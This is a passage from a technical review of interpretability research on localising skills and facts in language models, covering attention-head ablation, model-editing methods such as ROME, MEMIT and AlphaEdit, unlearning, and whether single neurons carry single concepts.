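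In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads also mattered beyond the dataset used to find them. Heads found with word problems lowered accuracy on bare sums by 60.2 points, and heads found with bare sums lowered accuracy on word problems by 37.2 points. Llama-3.2-1B did not have a single set of heads for mathematics. Its word-problem heads lowered accuracy on sums by only 2 points, and the five heads listed for one dataset include none of the five listed for the other.

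Most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B came from removing two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, which alone lowered its score on word problems by about 35 points. Swearing was even more concentrated, and the model produced 82% fewer profanities without L11H2. Code was more spread out, since removing the first head on its list lowered the score by 1.4 points and removing all five lowered it by 16.0.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) explains why two heads can matter so much to arithmetic. It traced how Llama-3-8B, a close relative, completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. A probe could extract the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons in each of these layers performed most of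 the computation. Many of them responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. According to Bair and colleagues, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second.

Removing the two heads therefore cuts off the supply of numbers but leaves the neurons that work out the answer in place. This explains why the heads are necessary for mathematics but far from sufficient. It also means the ablation disables the skill without deleting it, so a little further training might enable other heads to supply the numbers. A relearning test could reveal this, but Bair and colleagues did not run one. They describe their aim as locating skills rather than removing them reliably.

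### Heads that many skills need

The search kept returning the same few universal heads for different skills, so Bair and colleagues took these heads off the skill-specific lists before measuring the losses in the table above. They found them in the first or second layer of all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models. Removing L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B did the most damage, lowering the mathematics score by 81.3 points, the code score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. Without it, the model repeated a sentence from its own reasoning when it tried to solve word problems, and it wrote the same prime-testing function for every programming problem in MBPP.

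"Universal" is too strong a word for some of these heads, as the changes on individual tests show. (Arithmetic is the set of bare sums, and HumanEval is a second programming benchmark.)

| Head removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | MBPP | HumanEval | MMLU | Swearing | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −85.3 | −58.4 | −68.3 | −44.8 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −85.3 | −13.6 | −68.3 | −0.2 | −16.7 | +0.8 |
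| L0H31 | −9.1 | −2.6 | −25.6 | −68.3 | −4.4 | −12.5 | −0.9 |

Removing L1H29 left swearing and rhyme intact, although a score that counts profanities may not detect repetitive output. L1H31 was just as vital for mathematics, but removing it barely changed the MMLU score. Removing L0H31 eliminated the model's performance on one programming benchmark and hardly affected arithmetic.

L0H31 attends almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such heads usually matter little in models including Llama-3.1-8B. But that result comes from removing one head at a time and testing on MMLU, where removing L0H31 lowers the score by only 4.4 points. A researcher who ran only that test could easily have classed L0H31 as expendable.

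Removing head L0H27 from Qwen-2.5-14B lowered the code score by 44.5 points and the general score by only 1.9, which looks like the profile of an isolated code head. But it also lowered the mathematics score by 19.7 points, so a small loss on the general score cannot establish that removing one skill's heads leaves the other skills intact. That would require removing each skill's heads and testing the other three skills, for example removing the mathematics heads and testing code, swearing and rhyme. Bair and colleagues leave those cells blank in their detailed results, so nobody can calculate the selectivity ratio of Mueller and colleagues for the four skills.

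The team also tried to locate hazardous knowledge, using multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. This mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five heads for each topic lowered accuracy by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. The topics also shared heads. Different versions of the search selected L31H14, in the last layer, for biology, cybersecurity and even bare sums.

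In the smaller Llama models, removing a single head sharply lowered scores on all three topics. Without L0H14, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 23% and 26% on each, about what guessing among four options would give. MMLU fell to the same level, but word problems, programming and ARC Challenge changed by less than 2 points. Bair and colleagues suspect that this head handles the format of the topic and MMLU questions. The model may well retain its knowledge of biology but be unable to choose an option, so a researcher who used only these questions could mistake an inability to answer in this format for deleted knowledge.

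### How modular are these models?

Bair and colleagues conclude that transformers organise skills in a modular way. Their lists of heads for the four skills in Llama-3.1-8B seem to support this, since the only head on more than one list is L14H12, which appears under both swearing and rhyme. But two sets of five heads drawn at random from 1,024 would share 0.02 heads on average, so lists made up largely of noise would overlap just as little.

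Much of each list is probably noise. Measured against the less compute-intensive greedy search, 100 evaluations recovered on average half of its top two mathematics heads and a third of its top five, and 300 evaluations recovered 67% and 53%. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the lists from all four search methods include L16H21 and L15H13 for word problems, L24H31 for code, L11H2 for swearing and L0H29 for rhyme. The evidence is solid that one or two identifiable heads matter a great deal to each skill, and that they differ from skill to skill.

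*Weight Patching* (2026) examined six instruction-following tasks in two larger Llama models and found that very few of the most important heads and neurons served most or all of the tasks. In *CASS* (2026), the 20% of heads most selective for each task overlapped little between many pairs of tasks and moderately between coding and mathematics. The study measures selectivity relative to a head's average contribution over all tasks, so it tends to exclude heads that are important for every task.

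*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much ablating them affected memorised passages from different domains. The top 20% of heads for different domains overlapped less in larger models, but about 1.4% of the heads in a model with 32 billion parameters were important for every domain.

The strongest evidence against modularity comes from Li and Subramani, who found that removing one task's heads and MLP blocks damaged other tasks about as much as that task. They also split each pair of circuits into the parts that both tasks used and the parts exclusive to one. For most tasks, removing the exclusive parts hurt other tasks at least as much as the task that used them. Addition was the one exception. Removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic may be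 easier to localise than most skills, in which case the mathematics heads are a poor guide to the rest. Bair and colleagues tested only four skills, too few to show how typical the mathematics heads are.

Ablation can also understate a head's importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal about whether a statement was true. They gradually weakened this signal and then reversed it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these counteracted the signal. Many had also been counteracting it in the intact model, so removing the signal removed their opposition too, which looked like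 a repair.

On either account, a model can keep a skill after losing a part that normally contributes to it, so a search for large drops in accuracy may miss that part. Ahmad and colleagues add that zero and mean ablation remove amounts of signal that vary from prompt to prompt. If the same is true of the heads for mathematics and code, the drops in accuracy from ablating them are not directly comparable.

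### When removing a head improves a task

An ablation that improves other skills is also a sign of shared parts. In Bair and colleagues' comparison of search methods, removing the mathematics heads found by ProxySPEX raised the general score by 4.7 points. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, set out to find such improvements.

They searched three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For each task, they first removed each head on its own and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried removing each of the 165 possible pairs and triples of those ten, chose the best set of one to three heads, and tested it on new examples. Accuracy rose for all three models on all four tasks. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on sums, from 70.4% to 83.5%. Llama-3.2-3B gained 6.3 points on sums and 5.2 on programming.

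The other nine gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points. Some may be due to chance, since SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain in programming amounts to eight problems out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much the choice of heads depends on the sample of examples.

They also asked how successful training could produce a head that harms a task, and built a small model in which they could prove an answer. The model has three attention heads and learns two tasks from three features, U, V and W, each randomly +1 or −1. In task A, the input contains U and V, and the correct output is bV. In task B, the input contains U and W, and the correct output is aU + cW. Here a, b and c are positive constants. The model must therefore ignore U in task A but multiply it by a in task B.

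The model's output simplifies to w₀U + w₁V + w₂W, where each coefficient is the sum of what the three heads contribute. The average squared errors on the two tasks are

R_A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

R_B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training on both tasks equally sets w₁ to b and w₂ to c, which is ideal for both. The coefficient w₀ has to be the same for both tasks, so training sets it to the halfway point, a/2. If a is 2, the model multiplies U by 1 and is off by 1 on every example of either task.

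The minimum fixes the sums but not each head's contribution to them, which training determines. A head's contribution to a feature is approximately the product of four weights while those weights are small, and each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then sudden. The first head to grow rapidly for a given feature supplies nearly the whole coefficient, which removes almost all the error on that feature and, with it, the gradient that would have made the other heads grow. If the weights start at a scale of α, the other heads' contributions never exceed a constant times α⁴.

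Each head is equally likely to win each feature, and the three outcomes are independent. The head that wins U therefore has a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 probability of winning neither of the other features. In that case, removing it sets w₀ to roughly zero and leaves w₁ and w₂ almost unchanged. When a is 2, the squared error on task A falls from 1 to 0, and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. The training loss, which combines the two tasks, doubles because the intact network was already the best compromise between them.

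If the same head has learned both U and W, removing it still makes performance on task A perfect but harms task B even more. If it has learned U and V, removing it also removes the feature that task A needs. In the favourable cases, U is almost perfectly isolated, although no one assigned it to a head. The tasks are not isolated, because task B depends on two features that may be in different heads, and one of those features interferes with task A.

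The proof assumes conditions that make separation easier than in a language model. Each feature has its own direction, and the heads' weight matrices are diagonal, which prevents features from mixing. Superposition therefore cannot arise. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism produced the gains in the real models. For those models, they report accuracy only on the task for which they chose the heads, so it is unknown whether SmolLM3 became worse at other tasks when its arithmetic improved.

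## Facts edited one after another in the same weights

Removing a few attention heads can disable a broad skill such as arithmetic. A single fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, is a much smaller target, and researchers have mostly looked for facts in MLP blocks. They usually test this by rewriting the fact instead of switching a region off, then checking whether the model gives the new answer and its other answers stay the same. Rewriting thousands of facts in one model tests how many the same weights can hold without interfering with one another.

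### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a way to find facts, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a way to change them. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
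2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation vector back in its place. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector matters.

The team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single position recovered up to 8.7 points, and the best position was layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name. At that token, restoring MLP outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time recovered up to 6.6 points, and doing the same with attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. The team restored ten layers together because restoring the output of one block had almost no effect, so tracing points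 to a range of layers rather than a single block.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact.

### A weight matrix as a memory

An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first produces the neurons' activations, and the second, W, turns them into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats W as a memory in which the activations at the last token of a subject's name are a *key* k, and the output Wk is a *value* v that carries facts about the subject. To change a fact, ROME computes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict the new answer, and changes W so that k\* produces v\*.

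Many changes to W would achieve this. ROME picks the one that does least harm to the existing keys and values:

1. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. If W fits them with the smallest possible squared error, then WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Nobody has the full list of keys, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.
2. The new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*. Minimising the same error under this condition gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be found.
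3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The change is one column times one row, which is what "rank-one" means.
4. The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then gives Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

For any other key kⱼ, the output changes by p(v\* − Wk\*), where p = k\*ᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. The edit leaves the other fact unchanged only if p is zero, that is, if the two keys are orthogonal after weighting by C⁻¹. This weighting gives less weight to directions in which the existing keys have large components.

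A small example shows the effect of the weighting. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers and W = (3, 2). Fact 1 has the key (1, 0) and the value 3, and fact 2 has the key (1, 1) and the value 5, so the keys are 45 degrees apart. Without weighting, the smallest adjustment that changes fact 1 to 7 is W = (7, 2), which also moves fact 2 from 5 to 9. With the weighting, C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), p is zero, and the edit gives W = (7, −2), which changes fact 1 to 7 and leaves fact 2 at 5.

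Adding a third fact, with the key (0, 1) and the value 2, makes it impossible for any matrix to change fact 1 and preserve both of the others, because the key of fact 2 is the sum of the other two keys. C now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and p is ½ for fact 2 and −½ for fact 3. Changing fact 1 to 7 gives W = (7, 0), so fact 2 moves from 5 to 7 and fact 3 from 2 to 0. Fact 3 changes even though its key is at right angles to that of fact 1 in the ordinary sense. As in the toy models of superposition, interference arises when there are more items than dimensions.

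To test ROME, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to learn. It comes with three measures that later researchers have kept:

- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one.
- *Generalisation* is the same share for paraphrased prompts.
- *Specificity* is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer is still the more probable. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, the Louvre should still be in Paris.

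In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generalisation with one edit at a time. Specificity fell from 83.0% before editing to 78.9%. Each edit changes a fact in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit.

### Finding a fact and changing it

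ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew and using ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. If it mattered where a fact is stored, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

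At layer 6, which ROME uses by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with four editing methods and five versions of the task. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial version of the task that trained the model to answer correctly despite noise on the subject, the same condition that tracing uses.

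Their explanation is that a strong edit at one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. Causal tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing shows only where changing the weights can alter the answer, so a successful edit at layer 6 doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. The edit may also leave traces of the old fact in other layers, so rewriting a fact achieves less than isolating it.

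Tracing may still describe facts in general even if it fails for individual ones. In GPT-2 XL, the average tracing effect of the MLP blocks peaked around layer 17, and ROME's edits generalised best at layer 18. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed the importance of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best on average. The conjecture that any middle block can store any fact would also explain why the exact layer matters so little, but then a successful edit could not confirm where a fact is stored. The experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of knowledge. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still cite the result as a reason not to assume that localisation predicts the effect of changing a model.

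### Thousands of edits, together or in sequence

ROME's authors designed it to study single facts. Much of the same team then developed MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, in Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT does not force each new key to produce exactly the right value. It minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together, which gives the update

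Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the differences between the wanted and current values. C₀ is the estimate of C, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly to protect old facts. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the changes over six layers, so each layer needs only a small adjustment.

After 10,000 simultaneous edits from CounterFact, GPT-J scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity, down from 83.5% before editing. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, scored only slightly lower. Mixing two kinds of fact made little difference in batches of up to 700. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level because each measure compares the probabilities of two answers.

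Facts change over time, so in practice edits would arrive one after another. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made up to 1,000 ROME edits in sequence, each on a different subject, and repeated this with four samples of facts. At first nearly every new edit succeeded. Meanwhile, specificity declined, the model slowly lost earlier edits, and it became worse at tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

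Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model suddenly failed. It lost almost all earlier edits and could no longer do the other tasks, and new edits soon stopped working. The researchers traced each collapse to a single "disabling edit". On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Applying MEMIT in sequence produced the same two phases.

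*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) explains the damage with the quantity p from the rank-one update. After n edits, the error in the value of an unrelated fact is the sum of n terms, each equal to p for that fact's key and the edited fact's key, times the size of the edit. If all the keys were at right angles under the weighting, every term would be zero and edits could continue without loss.

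To see how far real models are from this, Hu and colleagues computed p for all pairs of 128 subjects in every layer of 11 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some pairs with substantial overlap. Larger models generally had less overlap.

A few pairs overlapped almost completely. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The value was also 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats such subjects as closely related. A simpler explanation may be that the names in each pair end the same way, in "ovsky" or ".1", since ROME takes the key from the last token of a name and little else has shaped that key in the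 first layer.

Hu and colleagues call this overlap the fundamental reason sequential editing fails. Their formula explains gradual damage well, since small errors add up over many edits. Whether it also explains disabling edits is less clear, because a sudden collapse requires one very large term in the sum, and the overlap measurements do not show which edits would produce one.

### Editing in the directions that old facts leave free

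*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to keep edits from affecting existing facts. While MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on the old keys, so the change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys of the facts to preserve. Such changes lie in the *null space* of K₀.

AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component. It then multiplies every proposed change by a projection matrix P, which keeps only the part in those directions. Since PK₀ = 0, the preserved keys give the same outputs as before. AlphaEdit searches the remaining changes for one that stores the new facts, stays small and disturbs earlier edits as little as possible.

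This works only if there are unused directions. In the example with two-entry keys, facts 1 and 2 already span both dimensions, so protecting both would make P zero and rule out any edit. In a real model, a few directions are almost unused but hardly any are completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if the corresponding eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also covers only the sampled facts. Changes to earlier edits are penalized, but this doesn't guarantee that those edits are preserved.

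Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence in Llama-3-8B. Efficacy was 98.9% with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after, so the edits still changed many answers about similar subjects. Specificity did not fall on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that measures it with randomly chosen unrelated questions (31.9% before, 32.6% after). The edits therefore interfered mainly with neighbouring facts, which random questions would not detect.

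Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated these experiments and extended them to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact in per cent, with specificity in brackets.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 (87.1) | 97.5 (66.5) | 48.2 (46.7) | 47.5 (44.9) |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 (89.5) | 99.3 (69.0) | 49.0 (49.5) | 69.4 (52.9) |
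| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 (78.1) | 99.5 (66.1) | 49.2 (51.3) | 48.5 (51.8) |
| GPT-J | 15.7 (83.4) | 99.8 (75.7) | 48.3 (51.4) | 97.8 (62.2) |

The results at 2,000 edits match the original ones. At 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the edits had used up the free directions, but that would not explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits. They leave open whether its recovery is real or caused by a fault in the evaluation.

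Llama-3-8B's general ability also declined. Over 10,000 edits, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Whether the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen-2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream. It also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but that model's scores were already near chance before editing.

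### What an edit count measures

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports two million edits, apparently the most in this literature. For each fact, the method takes the activations at the position of the answer and the gradient that would make the right answer more likely. It rescales both using running averages over all edits so far, which keeps later updates from growing as the model drifts. It then calculates the single weight change that best fits the whole batch. The method does not trace facts or look for the subject of a sentence.

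Gu and colleagues built a dataset of more than two million facts from Wikidata for this test and report that accuracy remained high throughout. An editor can therefore store many facts without locating any of them, which fits the findings of Hase and colleagues. But all the edits add to the same matrices, so the result does not show that each fact has a separate region that someone could later remove.

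UltraEdit again measures efficacy, generalisation and specificity, and it tests specificity with questions about unrelated facts. Its five datasets do not include CounterFact, which has harder questions about similar subjects. None of the three measures covers general ability or the quality of long texts. The reproduction of AlphaEdit shows why long texts matter. Even at 2,000 edits, when efficacy was above 99% in all three of the original models, they often generated incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan fixed a fault in the code that generated the text, but the problem remained, and they could not tell whether the editing caused it.

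High efficacy may not mean that the model can use the new fact. Gupta and colleagues edited zsRE facts phrased as questions, such as who designed a certain villa. After successful edits, the model still failed about 70% of the time when completing a sentence with the same fact.

### Locating knowledge in order to remove it

Location might matter more for deleting a fact than for replacing it, since a new answer can override the old one from almost anywhere. Hase and colleagues tested deletion, one of their five versions of the task, by changing the weights to make the correct answer as unlikely as possible. They then compared how well this worked at different layers with the tracing effects. Tracing was no more useful for deletion than for ordinary edits.

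Researchers on *unlearning*, the removal of unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, have tried finer methods of localisation. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for a set of examples to forget and another for a set to retain. It translates both circuits into logical formulas in which every neuron is either kept (1) or changed (0). A solver then searches for values that switch off the forget circuit and preserve the retain circuit.

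Suppose the forget circuit works if neuron A or neuron B is active, and the retain circuit works only if B and C are both active. Switching off the forget circuit requires deactivating both A and B, but preserving the retain circuit requires keeping B and C active. A is then a forget neuron, C is a retain neuron, and B is a conflict neuron because no value of B satisfies both requirements. CLUE trains the forget neurons for one pass through the data on forgetting alone, then trains the conflict neurons for five more passes on both forgetting and retaining. It leaves the rest unchanged. Where the circuits overlap, CLUE therefore produces a compromise between the two aims and does not separate the concepts.

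Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark with Zephyr-7B, and on harmful responses with Llama-2-7B. The models were meant to retain their ability to resolve pronouns, judge sentiment, recognise whether one text implies another, and perform logical operations. They compared CLUE with four other localisation methods, including one based on MEMIT, and with three methods that do not localise. They report that CLUE produced more forgetting, preserved the other abilities better and changed fewer parameters than earlier localisation methods.

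This is evidence that finer localisation can help, but CLUE also trains the neurons it finds differently from competing methods. Applying the same two-stage training to an equal number of random neurons would separate the two effects. The main measure of forgetting is low accuracy on the forget set, and CLUE's standard training teaches the model to respond differently to those examples. A model can learn to do this while keeping the underlying knowledge, so a relearning test is needed to show how much CLUE removed.

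## Single neurons as carriers of single concepts

If most neurons serve only one concept, conflict neurons like those in CLUE will be rare, and a list of neurons is a good way to define a concept's region. But removing one concept will damage others if a typical neuron serves several unrelated concepts. In the early 2020s, much of the field came to believe that neurons typically do serve several, and stopped treating them as units of analysis. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reopened the question with evidence that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed.

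### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

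Superposition, as in toy models, explains polysemantic neurons well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds evidence from a language model in which only a few neurons per MLP block can be active at once. Most of the model's neurons had a single meaning, and compressing them produced polysemantic ones.

On this view, the remedy is to look for better units than neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations a as a longer list of features f, and then to rebuild the activations from that list:

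f = ReLU(Ea + c)

a′ = Df + d

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d to minimise the squared error between a and a′ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. The penalty, which is the same kind used in the Lasso search for attention heads, keeps nearly all the entries of f at zero for any one input. Each column of D is the direction of one learned feature. Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features that were easier to interpret.

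Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations only approximately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Part of a concept targeted for removal may therefore survive in what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The learned features are also directions in activations, so permanently removing a concept still requires finding the weights that produce them. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) attempts this by splitting the parameters into more interpretable parts, editing those that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, and recombining the parts.

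*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that these tools can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove that superposition caused the problem. Early in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of learned features.

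### The two signs of a gated neuron

Most current language models have *gated* neurons, usually of a type called SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u. If x is the vector it receives from the residual stream, its activation is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate, which is either open or nearly closed. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. The table shows what happens when g·x is 3 or −3 and u·x is 2 or −2.

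| g·x | u·x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (gate open) | 2 | 5.72 | Adds a large amount of w |
| 3 (gate open) | −2 | −5.72 | Adds a large amount of −w |
| −3 (gate nearly closed) | 2 | −0.28 | Adds a little of −w |
| −3 (gate nearly closed) | −2 | 0.28 | Adds a little of w |

A strong negative activation has as much effect as a strong positive one, but it occurs on different inputs and adds the opposite vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, and report that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions. Researchers therefore describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two *poles*.

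Setting a neuron's weights to zero removes both poles. If the positive pole helps with chess and the negative pole with recipes, removing only chess requires blocking the positive activations while the model runs. Even a neuron with two clear poles may therefore be a poor unit for permanent removal.

### Mixtures of related things

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image model, that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

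InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. This held across a 300-fold range of model sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a smaller version had a single car neuron where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

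The essay's preliminary estimate for the open language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Most of the remaining mixtures seem to come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to adjacent ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

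This account and superposition predict different damage from removing a concept. If superposition is the cause, removing chess may damage unrelated subjects, as in the toy models. If Cammarata is right, most of the damage will be to closely related concepts. For example, in a small model with a single car neuron, switching off whole neurons could not remove sports cars without also removing lorries. Questions about similar subjects, like those in CounterFact, would then reveal most of the damage.

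### Pruning weak activations and sorting strong ones

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested these ideas on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. On every token, the team kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

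A neuron's influence thus comes mainly from its strongest activations, which Tigges and colleagues place above the 97th percentile for the positive pole and below the 3rd for the negative one. But a small rise in average loss could hide a large decline in one ability. Part of the paper is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations (the last row of the table above), so some weak activations may be important despite their small size.

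The team then asked what a neuron does when strongly active. For different inputs, they traced the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They grouped similar traces into *modes*, each corresponding to one function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

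Two texts on unrelated subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same causes and effects in both. A developer who wants to remove a concept groups texts by subject, so a neuron with one mode can still serve several concepts that the developer would want to separate.

AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating it as the best possible replacement of this kind could.

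Good descriptions of neurons are evidence for treating neurons as units only if other directions are harder to describe. A researcher can test this by taking a random mixture of neurons, collecting the texts that activate it most and describing those too. Szegedy and colleagues ran a similar test on image models in 2013 and found random mixtures about as interpretable as single neurons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but they report their headline figures of 95% and 73% without such a comparison, so these figures do not establish that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions.

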